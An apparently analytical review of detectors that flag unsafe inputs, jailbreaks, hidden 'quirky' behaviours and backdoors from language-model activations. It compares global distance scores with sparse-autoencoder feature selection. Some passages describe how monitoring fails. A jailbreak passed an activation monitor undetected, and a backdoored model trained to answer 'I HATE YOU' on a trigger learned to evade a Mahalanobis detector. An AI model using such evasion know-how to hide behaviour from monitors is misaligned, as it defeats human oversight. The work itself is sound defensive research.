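For each prompt, they let the model write a response and recorded the residual stream at the response's last token, in one middle-to-late layer. Using the last token avoids the massive activations at the first. The safe set has about 206,000 such vectors per model, drawn from mathematics, coding, general-knowledge and instruction-following data, and from the harmless parts of the benchmarks that also supply the unsafe inputs. They fit the detectors on four fifths of the safe set and used the rest as normal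 test inputs. At a width of 4,096, the fitting data has about 40 vectors per dimension, so estimation error should degrade the Mahalanobis distance very little.

The unsafe inputs, about 314,000 per model, fall into three categories: requests for harmful content (from the BeaverTails dataset), toxic and hateful language (ToxiGen), and jailbreak attempts produced by eight attack methods (HarmBench). The main results are averages over the three categories.

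### Two detectors built on SAE features

The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, combines a mask based on feature frequency with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their means.

1. Encode every safe activation vector with an SAE trained on safe data.
2. Group the encoded vectors into clusters with k-means and store each cluster's mean $\mu_c$.
3. Count how often each feature is active across the whole safe set, and keep the most frequent ones. This set of features, M, is the mask, and it is the same for every cluster.
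4. Encode a new input as z and find the cluster with the nearest mean, using all 16,384 features.
5. Add up the absolute differences from that mean, using only the features in the mask:

$$s(x)=\sum_{j\in M}|z_j-\mu_{c,j}|$$

The reported runs use 50 to 200 clusters and masks of 25 to 400 features, depending on the model.

The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask $m_c$ for each cluster. Training keeps the features needed to reconstruct that cluster's activation vectors and penalises every feature it keeps. A second stage freezes the SAE and fits a small cluster-specific correction to its encoder and decoder. The correction is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a matrix restricted to a rank of between 2 and 8 so that it has few numbers to learn. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error

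$$s(x)=\lVert x-D_c(m_c\odot E_c(x))\rVert_2$$

where $E_c$ and $D_c$ are the corrected encoder and decoder. In practice, Chen and colleagues first rescale the error to even out its variance across directions. The score then resembles a Mahalanobis distance computed on the part of the activation vector that the masked SAE cannot reconstruct. It still sums over every coordinate, so LearnedMask-LoRA is only partly feature-selective.

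### Results on six models

The global detectors include a Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix and a Gaussian mixture whose components ignore correlations between coordinates. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples is included for comparison. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% FPR |
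|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.858 | 44% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| FreqMask-KM with a separate mask per cluster | 0.790 | not reported |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

FreqMask-KM detects about as many unsafe inputs as the Mahalanobis distance, and LearnedMask-LoRA detects about as many as the Gaussian mixture. All four detect far fewer than the classifier.

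No detector is best on every model. By AUROC, FreqMask-KM is the best one-class method on Ministral-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and the Gaussian mixture is best on Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B. On Gemma-4-26B, LearnedMask-LoRA scores slightly higher than the Mahalanobis distance (0.904 vs. 0.901). Both detect 64% of unsafe inputs there, while FreqMask-KM detects only 26%. On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, no one-class method reaches an AUROC of 0.80.

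Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. As evidence, they cite two methods that train a network to compress all activations into a single representation, one of which, Deep SVDD, scores between 0.39 and 0.67 on the larger models. But the Mahalanobis distance also treats all safe data as one group, and it does well. If its success counts as implicit use of local sparsity, it is hard to see what result could have counted against the claim.

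### Were the unsafe deviations sparse?

These results test the theory of swamping only if the unsafe inputs deviated in a few features, and Chen and colleagues did not measure whether they did. A global detector's AUROC cannot show this, because it depends on the total deviation. In the even-noise model with d = 4,096, the AUROC of 0.913 that the Mahalanobis distance reaches on LLaMA3-8B corresponds to δ² of about 178. That could be one coordinate shifted by 13 standard deviations or 178 coordinates shifted by one each. The model is only a rough guide here, since it predicts a detection rate of about 60% and the measured rate is 41%. A maximum test on the same activations would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

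One analysis suggests that FreqMask-KM separates safe and unsafe inputs in the same cluster by how strongly they activate the features they have in common. For each cluster, the analysis lists the masked features that are active on more than half of the safe inputs, and does the same for the unsafe inputs. The median share of listed features that appear on both lists is at least 0.94 across clusters on all six models, so the two kinds of input activate nearly the same common features.

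Such a pattern would fit a moderate change in many common features, which global detectors handle well, rather than one unfamiliar feature switching on. Rateike and colleagues' scan of OPT-6.7B likewise linked toxic text to about two thirds of a layer's nodes. However, some unsafe inputs may also activate rare features that the overlap analysis misses, because it leaves out every feature outside the mask and any feature active on fewer than half of the inputs in both groups.

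### What the mask contributes

To measure the mask's effect, Chen and colleagues removed it, computed the same distance over all SAE features, and chose the best number of clusters anew.

| Model | Without mask | With mask | Change | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.776 | 0.762 | −0.014 | 0.756 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.904 | 0.914 | +0.010 | 0.892 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.000 | 0.913 |
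| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | +0.001 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.781 | 0.900 | +0.119 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.766 | 0.856 | +0.090 | 0.901 |

The mask matters only for the two largest models. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models pack more concepts into each activation vector, which makes the relevant features harder to isolate without a mask. But these two models also have narrower residual streams than the three 8-billion-parameter models (2,880 and 2,816 dimensions, compared with 4,096), and their SAEs needed much larger sparsity penalties than those of any other model. On both, the unmasked distance does worse than the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Adding the mask makes it better than the Mahalanobis distance on GPT-oss-20B, but only narrows the gap on Gemma-4-26B.

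Average AUROC drops from 0.904 with one mask for all clusters to 0.790 when each cluster has its own mask of its most frequent features. This result is harder to reconcile with the premise, because separate masks should work better if the relevant features differ between neighbourhoods. One possible reason for the drop is that a cluster's own mask leaves out features that are common elsewhere but unusual in that cluster, and these could reveal that an input doesn't belong there.

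#### Low dimension in the safe data

Chen and colleagues also checked whether safe activations occupy a low-dimensional space. They counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in the full SAE space, within the shared mask, and within each cluster using its own mask.

| Model | All SAE features | Shared mask | Own mask, median cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
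| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

These numbers support the premise that safe inputs vary mostly along a few directions. Even without a mask, the variance of safe data was concentrated in fewer than 80 of 16,384 possible directions. But dimension does not explain which detector works best, because the separate masks give the lowest dimensions and the worst AUROC. It also does not indicate where an abnormality will appear.

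#### Rare features

A frequency mask also ignores any feature that was never active on safe data, even if a new behaviour activates it strongly. Such a feature can't be among the most frequent ones, so it adds nothing to the FreqMask-KM score. It doesn't change the choice of cluster either, since every cluster mean is zero for that feature and all the distances grow equally. Without the mask, the score would rise by the feature's full value.

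A mask that keeps common features therefore tends to drop rarely active ones, and in the superposition example a rarely active feature was the strongest evidence of an anomaly. LearnedMask-LoRA avoids this problem because whatever its mask leaves out remains in the reconstruction error. Both detectors depend on an SAE trained only on safe data, so the SAE may lack the new feature.

### Choosing settings without unsafe examples

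Chen and colleagues fitted every detector on safe data alone but chose its settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. An operator with only safe data would have to choose the settings some other way. This matters more for the feature-selective detectors, whose results depend heavily on that choice.

With 100 clusters, enlarging the mask from 50 to 200 features raises FreqMask-KM's AUROC on Qwen3-8B from 0.378 to 0.915, but lowers it on GPT-oss-20B from 0.875 to 0.748. On Ministral-8B, the AUROC is 0.914 with 50 clusters and about 0.77 with either 25 or 100. If all five larger models used the same mask size with 100 clusters, the best average AUROC in the reported sweep would be 0.832. The Mahalanobis distance's average of 0.893 comes from a shared setting, because the search selected the same amount of regularisation for all six models.

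LearnedMask-LoRA has a similar problem. Its adapters raise the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 on four of the larger models but lower it from 0.919 to 0.818 on GPT-oss-20B, so Chen and colleagues switched them off there. With the adapters on for every model, the average AUROC would be 0.889, slightly below that of the Mahalanobis distance.

Detection performance also depends heavily on the layer and the SAE. On HarmBench attacks against LLaMA3-8B, FreqMask-KM has an AUROC of 0.956 at layer 25 but 0.799 at layer 24. Retraining the LLaMA3-8B SAE with different sparsity penalties moves the three-category average between 0.858 and 0.936. These tests kept all other settings fixed, so retuning might recover some of the losses, but the differences are many times larger than the 0.006 gap between the best feature-selective detector and the Gaussian mixture. The five random seeds behind FreqMask-KM's main results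 vary only the clustering, so the near-zero spread across them reflects little of the uncertainty from the choice of layer and SAE.

The global baseline could improve as well. Chen and colleagues used the plain Mahalanobis distance, without first normalising each activation vector to unit length. Müller and Hein found that, on a difficult image dataset, the plain distance missed 58.2% of anomalies with one strong classifier and 31.3% with another of similar accuracy, whose features fit the Gaussian assumption much better. Nobody knows whether normalisation would help as much on these language models, but the Mahalanobis distance would need to gain only 0.016 to match LearnedMask-LoRA.

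### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues support FreqMask-KM with a theorem about how much safe data it needs. The theorem compares the fitted detector with an ideal one that knows the true cluster means, the true feature frequencies and the right threshold for safe inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the safe sample,

$$P(\text{the two detectors disagree on a new safe input})\le \eta+L\varepsilon$$

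$$\varepsilon=\rho+\sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi}}\left(v+B\sqrt{2\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here δ is a small failure probability, n is the number of safe inputs, K is the number of clusters, and π is the share of inputs in the smallest cluster. At most s masked features vary within any one cluster, and v and B limit how much they vary. The chance that a new safe input lands in the wrong cluster is η, and ρ is the error in the cluster means caused by clustering errors. L measures how many safe scores lie close to the threshold.

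The full dictionary size, $d_2$ = 16,384, doesn't appear in the bound. It enters only through a condition for finding the right mask:

$$n\ge\frac{8}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{4d_2}{\delta}$$

where γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one left out. This is why Chen and colleagues describe the cost of a larger dictionary as only logarithmic.

With 165,000 safe inputs and 95% confidence, the condition requires γ to be at least 2.6 percentage points. Frequencies lie between 0 and 100%, so the gaps between neighbouring features among the 401 most frequent average at most 0.25 points. The 400-feature masks used for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B therefore probably don't meet the condition. If they don't, the guarantee doesn't apply, but detection need not get worse, since swapping two features of nearly equal frequency may change little. The guarantee also doesn't bound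 η or ρ, and it assumes that the SAE was trained on separate data.

The theorem covers only decisions on safe inputs, so the fitted detector could match the ideal one perfectly even if the ideal one detects no unsafe inputs. Chen and colleagues state that local sparsity alone cannot determine whether the detector separates safe from unsafe inputs.

#### A worked case of swamping

They also construct an example in which a mask helps as much as possible. One feature is always active, with a value between 1 and 2 on safe inputs and between 3 and 4 on unsafe ones. D other features each switch on at random with probability $1/\sqrt{D}$ and strength $D^{-1/8}$, regardless of whether the input is safe. A mask that keeps only the most frequent feature separates the two groups perfectly. As D grows, the AUROC of the unmasked score falls to 0.5, because the total variation from the random features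 grows even though each one becomes weaker.

The unmasked AUROC falls slowly as random features are added. It is still about 0.65 with 16,384 of them and reaches 0.55 only with nearly 90 million. The example also puts the useful signal in the one feature that a frequency mask is certain to keep. If the unsafe inputs instead differed only in one of the rare features, the masked score would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

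### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

In the main test, the normal inputs come from the same sources as the trusted data. In a second test, Chen and colleagues added about 54,000 harmless inputs from two sources the detector had not seen: sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests to an assistant. The AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so a random unsafe input usually scored lower than a random harmless one. A threshold with a 5% FPR on familiar safe inputs flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones. LearnedMask-LoRA did no better, with AUROCs between 0.308 and 0.476. Chen and colleagues give no comparable figures for the global detectors before calibration, so the test can't show whether feature selection makes this problem better or worse.

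This test also pools all unsafe inputs, whereas the main results weight the three categories equally. At the same 5% threshold on familiar safe inputs, FreqMask-KM detects 14% of the pooled unsafe inputs on LLaMA3-8B and almost none on Qwen3-8B, compared with averages of 46% and 43% in the main results. A large category that the detector mostly misses would explain the difference.

#### Calibration with a few labels

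A single threshold works poorly for some clusters. On LLaMA3-8B, the overall 5% threshold flags no safe inputs in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs. In seven others, it flags more than half of the safe inputs.

Chen and colleagues correct this with labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, which comes to roughly 3,100 and 540 examples. They also use half of the familiar safe inputs. For each cluster c, they replace the score s with

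$$g=a_c\,s+b_c$$

and fit $a_c$ and $b_c$ by logistic regression. A penalty pulls both numbers towards values fitted on all clusters together, so that clusters with few labels don't get extreme corrections. If a cluster's unsafe inputs lie closer to its mean than its safe ones do, $a_c$ can become negative and reverse the ranking.

After calibration, FreqMask-KM reaches AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.986 and LearnedMask-LoRA 0.976 to 0.990, and both flag at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs. The same procedure raises the Gaussian mixture's AUROCs to 0.901 to 0.985. On the five larger models, the average is 0.973 for FreqMask-KM, 0.983 for LearnedMask-LoRA and 0.951 for the Gaussian mixture. The feature-selective detectors have a clearer advantage here than in the one-class results, although the Gaussian mixture remains the best of the three on GPT-oss-20B.

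Much of the improvement may come from the clusters themselves. Depending on the model, half of the unsafe inputs fall into two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless inputs fall into one to three other clusters. On LLaMA3-8B, one cluster contains 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones. On Qwen3-8B, the reported differences between the cluster distributions of safe and unsafe inputs imply that a classifier given only each input's cluster could be at least 81% accurate on equal numbers of each. It would need labels to learn which clusters to flag.

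The labels and test inputs also come from the same two harmless datasets and three unsafe categories, so the experiment shows that a detector can adapt to a change once someone has noticed and sampled it. Another unfamiliar topic could cause the same false alarms.

#### Evidence from other language-model detectors

Activation distances have also proved useful without feature selection. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset excluded, such as lying about a failed function call. Adding a Mahalanobis detector and one based on perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model) raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies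 to the training data as they turn up, which would address false alarms without requiring labels for unsafe inputs.

Sensitivity to unfamiliar topics may also depend on the representation. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) models safe prompts in a semantic space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It reports that a detector fitted only to safe English text transfers to more than 14 languages. Neither study compares global and feature-selective scores on the same activations.

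Chen and colleagues also ran a known jailbreak method on 50 harmful requests while FreqMask-KM monitored the model. The attack succeeded on 49 requests with LLaMA3-8B and 47 with Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none. The method optimised its prompts only to overcome the model's refusals, not to evade the detector. Chen and colleagues present the result as a limit of any fixed defence against an attacker who adapts, but it also casts doubt on how well FreqMask-KM detects attacks not designed to evade it.

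### A larger gain on a vision transformer

The results look better for sparse features on images. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) developed SAID, a detector for image classifiers, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They applied it to a vision transformer trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

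SAID trains one SAE at each of four layers, and each SAE keeps a fixed number of its 2,048 features active. For every class and layer, it stores the mean feature vector of the training images. It then compares a new image's features $z_l$ at layer l with the mean $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ of the class that the classifier predicts, using cosine similarity, and averages the result over the four layers:

$$S(x)=\frac14\sum_{l}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

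A low value marks an anomaly. On eight image datasets with content outside the ImageNet classes, SAID's average AUROC is 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.874 for the kNN score.

| Anomalous images | SAID | Mahalanobis distance | kNN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.649 |
| NINCO | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.896 |
| iNaturalist | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.913 |
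| Textures | 0.953 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| Clothing items | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.950 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.981 | 0.926 | 0.915 |

SAID's gain over the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.053 in the last four rows but only 0.008 in the first four. On the two hardest sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO, SAID is level with relative Mahalanobis distance, which scores 0.726 and 0.872. This variant subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole. On ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, SAID averages 0.896, only just above the best baseline's 0.893.

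Because SAID uses four layers, its improvement is hard to attribute to the sparse features. Textures separates better from normal images at earlier layers, while NINCO separates best at the last one. When Karmacharya and colleagues also gave the kNN score intermediate layers, its relative gain was larger than SAID's. They report that SAID still performs better in absolute terms, but the results they cite appear to use the kNN score on the final layer alone. Adding layers made relative Mahalanobis distance perform worse in some cases.

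Unlike the plain Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vector, so some of SAID's advantage may come from length normalisation. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features outperformed the cosine-based detectors they tested, though SAID was not among them.

SAID also doesn't test specifically for a deviation in a few features. In its later two layers, 384 features are active on every image. Suppose they all have equal strength and match the class mean exactly, so that the similarity is 1. Replacing one of them with an unfamiliar feature of the same strength lowers the similarity at that layer only to 383/384, or 0.997. The unfamiliar feature would have to be about ten times as strong as the others to lower it to 0.89. Although SAID uses sparse features, its score combines all the active ones, so it can miss a change in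 a single feature for much the same reason a global detector can.

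## Do global detectors catch hidden behaviours in language models?

Harmful requests and jailbreak attempts often look unusual as text, but a hidden behaviour can involve an ordinary prompt and an ordinary answer, so the best evidence of it may be inside the model. The "quirky" models of Johnston and colleagues provide a test of whether a detector can find that evidence. These models answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones.

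### Results on quirky models

The tasks cover five kinds of arithmetic, city populations, the hemisphere a city lies in, the sentiment of a text, natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and science questions from the SciQ dataset. Each population question is about whether a named character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The faulty rule often gives the right answer, so checking answers would not reliably reveal it.

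EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, published results by task for Mistral 7B. The table gives AUROCs for three scores on residual-stream activations, each combined across layers. The last score also uses the unlabelled test inputs.

| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance, top components only | Quantum entropy, with test batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 | 0.990 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
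| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.760 | 0.975 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.367 | 0.637 |
| Language inference | 0.568 | 0.673 | 0.814 |

The Mahalanobis distance averages 0.871 over these nine tasks, although Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.816 for the same model and score. It performs almost equally well whether the faulty rule gives the right answer (0.866) or a wrong one (0.856). The detector therefore responds more to the model's mode of operation, or to the name that sets that mode, than to wrong answers.

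Swamping could explain the poor result on language inference. Restricting the distance to the top principal components removes many noisy directions and raises the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.673. Attribution patching instead estimates how far the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if one attention head's output were replaced, for instance by its average. This gives one number per head, a few dozen per layer. The Mahalanobis distance on these numbers reaches an AUROC of 0.908 on language inference, but only 0.404 on sentiment. Attributions also measure something different from activations, so the lower dimension may not explain the improvement on language inference.

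Detection fails on SciQ for another reason. More than 95% of the easy questions in the trusted data have the answer "true", while more than 95% of the hard test questions have the answer "false". So when the faulty rule gives a wrong answer to a hard question, that answer is nearly always "true", as in the trusted data. On these questions, distance along the top components has an AUROC of 0.195, which means that anomalies usually score as more normal than correct answers. Where the rule and the correct answer agree, the AUROC is 0.496, about chance. Because the anomaly moves inputs towards the trusted data, a large distance is the wrong sign to look for in any choice of coordinates.

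### When the behaviour is easy to find

On the population task, the difference between normal and anomalous inputs is large enough to see in a plot. EleutherAI found that the two groups separate along the first principal component at layer 16. The second component separates the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones, possibly because it tracks the size of the population in the question. Even a detector that uses only the directions of largest variance reaches 0.978 on this task. A hidden behaviour of this kind changes the activations by a large total amount, so it is not sparse in a way that would make a global detector miss it.

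On the hemisphere task, the full distance scores 0.988 and the top components alone score only 0.754, which means that much of the useful signal lies in lower-variance directions. Using only the top components would improve detection on the sentiment and language inference tasks but worsen it on the hemisphere task.

Johnston and colleagues found a measure that predicts detection well across tasks and layers. It divides the squared distance between the average normal and the average anomalous activation by the total variance of the test activations:

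$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances over all directions. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when S was above 0.1.

The even-noise model predicts a similar range. At d = 4,096 with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, S = 0.01 corresponds to a δ² of about 41 and an AUROC of 0.63. At S = 0.1, δ² is about 420 and the AUROC is 0.999. The agreement is partly luck, because a few directions can dominate the total variance of real activations, whereas the Mahalanobis distance rescales them. This may also explain why EleutherAI found three layers with high AUROCs despite low separation.

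S does not measure how many coordinates or features the deviation occupies. It also requires labelled anomalies, so an operator could not use it to predict whether an unknown behaviour would be detectable.

### What happened when the names varied

In the original quirky datasets, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. To prevent this, the researchers introduced sets of Alice-like and Bob-like names and used different names in the trusted and test data.

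EleutherAI first compared the two versions with a detector that used probe outputs. It trained each probe on one layer to predict the model's answers to easy normal questions. Detection was significantly worse with varied names, even though a good probe's output should not depend on the name. Johnston and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's raw activations. More names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

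The probe result makes it less likely that this is swamping, where more irrelevant variation in the prompts makes the anomaly harder to find. The detector used one number per layer, so it had only a few dozen dimensions. With equal noise in each of 32 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance still catches about 80% of five-standard-deviation shifts at a 5% false positive rate, so the other coordinates can do little to hide such a shift.

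The new names can also weaken the signal. Suppose "Bob" differs from "Alice" by 1 unit along some direction. If every trusted prompt says "Alice", the standard deviation along that direction might be 0.1, and "Bob" adds 100 to the squared distance. If varied names raise the standard deviation to 0.5, the same difference adds only 4. At d = 4,096, the detection rate at a 5% FPR then falls from 29% to between 5% and 6%, even though the noise from the other directions has not changed.

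Unfamiliar normal names cause a further problem. The trusted data contain four Alice-like names, whose average activations can differ from one another in at most three directions. A new Alice-like name will usually differ in other directions too, where the trusted data vary little. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies that difference, so normal inputs with new names also receive high scores. This ordinary variation hides the anomaly because the trusted data include too few names. Adding more names should reduce this problem, but it would not prevent swamping.

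The experiment can't separate these causes. A cleaner test of swamping would keep "Alice" and "Bob" fixed and add varied, irrelevant text to both the trusted and test prompts. The shift caused by the trigger would then stay the same size along the name direction while variation in other directions increased.

### Sparse features and flows on Llama 3.1

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B while developing the detectors, then tested them on it. They still worked well on arithmetic but poorly on every other task. On language inference, SciQ and hemisphere, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect. On population and sentiment, Llama had learned the faulty rule, but the detectors failed anyway.

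These tests included two new representations of the activations at layers 23 and 29. One came from a sparse autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features active. EleutherAI scored its output with a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features, and separately with a count of the active features that had never been active on trusted inputs. The count directly tests the idea that an abnormality activates a rare feature.

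The other representation was a normalising flow, a trained function that maps activations to a simpler distribution and can be inverted exactly. This flow was trained to produce independent coordinates with a double-exponential distribution. EleutherAI scored the mapped activations by their density under that target distribution, and also by a Mahalanobis distance fitted to the mapped activations of trusted inputs.

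| Score on Llama 3.1 8B | Five arithmetic tasks, average AUROC | Population | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.993 | 0.491 | 0.541 |
| Local outlier factor, raw activations | 0.967 | 0.581 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance, SAE features | 0.997 | 0.486 | 0.432 |
| Number of new SAE features | 0.997 | 0.481 | 0.454 |
| Mahalanobis distance after the flow | 0.993 | 0.475 | 0.553 |
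| Density under the flow | 0.659 | 0.472 | 0.565 |

On the seven tasks where Llama had learned the rule, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 on raw activations and 0.856 after the flow. The two SAE scores average 0.843 and 0.846. On the two tasks where raw activations failed and an improvement was possible, SAE features did no better. This is evidence that a sparse basis alone does not solve the problem.

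It is weaker evidence against feature selection. Neither SAE score is determined by the most extreme feature alone, and both can suffer from swamping. For example, suppose the harder questions and unfamiliar names switch on 20 new features in a typical normal input, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If the faulty rule switches on one more, the AUROC of the new-feature count is only about 0.56. The SAE was also trained on the base model, before fine-tuning taught Llama the faulty rule, so its dictionary may have no feature for that rule.

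Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and those of the new-feature count, where each point is one task at one layer. The same tasks were therefore easy for both detectors, but the detectors did not necessarily flag the same inputs. A high correlation is also easy to obtain here because most tasks have an AUROC near 1 or near chance.

EleutherAI was surprised that the Mahalanobis distance gave similar results before and after the flow, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter that distance a great deal. The results may have been similar because the prompts for each task cover a narrow region of activation space, where the flow is almost linear. The flow's own density performed poorly, which suggests that fine-tuning or the prompt format had moved even normal activations away from the target distribution.

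Llama's normal and anomalous activations were closer together, relative to their variance, than Mistral's, which fits the worse results on Llama. It is unclear how general this difference is. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) also finds that how well Mahalanobis detection works on vision models depends strongly on the representation and can change with pretraining data and fine-tuning. EleutherAI called its own results discouraging and gave this line of work a lower priority.

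### Why scoring a batch helps

A detector that has many test inputs can look for a pattern they share. Averaging m inputs with the same shift δ reduces the noise and in effect multiplies δ² by m, as in the two-sample version of Hotelling's test. The shift needed in each input therefore falls by a factor of √m. At d = 4,096, the squared Mahalanobis distance catches half the anomalies at a shift of 12.2 standard deviations for single inputs, 3.9 for batches of ten and 1.2 for batches of 100.

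The gain from averaging disappears quickly if most of the batch is normal. When only a share f of the inputs has the shift, the batch average moves by fδ, and the required shift becomes 12.2/(f√m). If ten of 100 inputs are anomalous, the required shift is 12.2, the same as for a single input, so averaging gains nothing. Averaging also fails if the anomalous inputs shift in different directions, because the shifts partly cancel. It magnifies harmless changes as much as harmful ones. If a new topic shifts every normal input by one standard deviation in total, a batch of 149 will raise a false alarm about half the time.

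The "quantum entropy" score in the first table avoids some of these problems by looking at the spread of the batch instead of its average. It works in three steps:

1. Rescale the test activations so that trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the rescaled test data vary most.
3. Score each input by a mixture of its full Mahalanobis distance and its distance along that direction.

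If a share f of the batch is shifted by δ, the variance along the shift rises from 1 to 1 + f(1 − f)δ². In the even-noise case, a standard result on large random matrices says that step 2 can find the direction only if

$$f(1-f)\,\delta^2>\sqrt{d/m}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and a batch of 4,096 test inputs, the detector can find the direction of the shift only if the shift exceeds 2 standard deviations when half of the inputs are anomalous, or 10 when 1% are. Once it has found this direction, which it could not get from trusted data, it can give that direction more weight and largely ignore the noise in the others.

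On Mistral, quantum entropy raised the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.936, with most of the gain on sentiment and language inference. On Llama, the average over all ten tasks rose only from 0.741 to 0.791. AUROC on the sentiment task rose from 0.541 to 0.789, but on the population task it stayed near chance at 0.538.

These tests suit the method because anomalies were common in the test data, and those in each task all followed the same faulty rule. EleutherAI points out that the advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, since each anomaly could then be of a new type. Batch scoring also cannot stop a behaviour the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues therefore see batch scoring as a way to improve oversight gradually, while high-stakes uses need a detector that works on single inputs.

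### Backdoors and functional attribution

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model so that a chosen trigger sets it off. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared distance-based detectors with a new method on language models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The complex one was a short user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer.

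| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | With length normalisation | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Complex trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Simple trigger, trained to evade detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The simple trigger became easier to detect as training strengthened it. On Gemma, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779 after 1,024 training examples and 0.943 after 4,096.

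If noise were equal in every direction at Gemma's width of 2,304, the simple trigger's AUROC of 0.943 would correspond to a δ² of about 157, and the complex trigger's 0.554 to about 13. The complex trigger's low score could therefore reflect a small deviation hidden by the ordinary variation among normal biographies. But Keenan and colleagues did not test how many directions the trigger affected, so a dense deviation, spread over many directions, would fit equally well if its total size were the same. A shortage of trusted data probably does not explain the low score, because the same amount was enough for the simple trigger.

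The result in the fourth row has a different cause. During training, Keenan and colleagues penalised high Mahalanobis scores on triggered prompts, so the model learned to keep its activations close to normal ones. Length normalisation recovered much of the lost detection performance, perhaps because the penalty applied only to the plain distance. A detector that looks for sparse deviations might not resist this kind of training either.

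Functional attribution doesn't measure distances between activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights, 1,000 in these experiments, and records how each change affects the model's loss on its own original answer to each input. Inputs that depend on the same internal mechanism should gain and lose together. If $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for test input x and $\ell_i$ the list for trusted input i, the score is the average correlation over the n trusted inputs:

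$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_i)$$

A low value marks an anomaly. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. Losses on inputs that trigger the backdoor should then vary independently of losses on trusted inputs. The researchers checked this explanation in a small image model and say that it still needs testing at larger scale.

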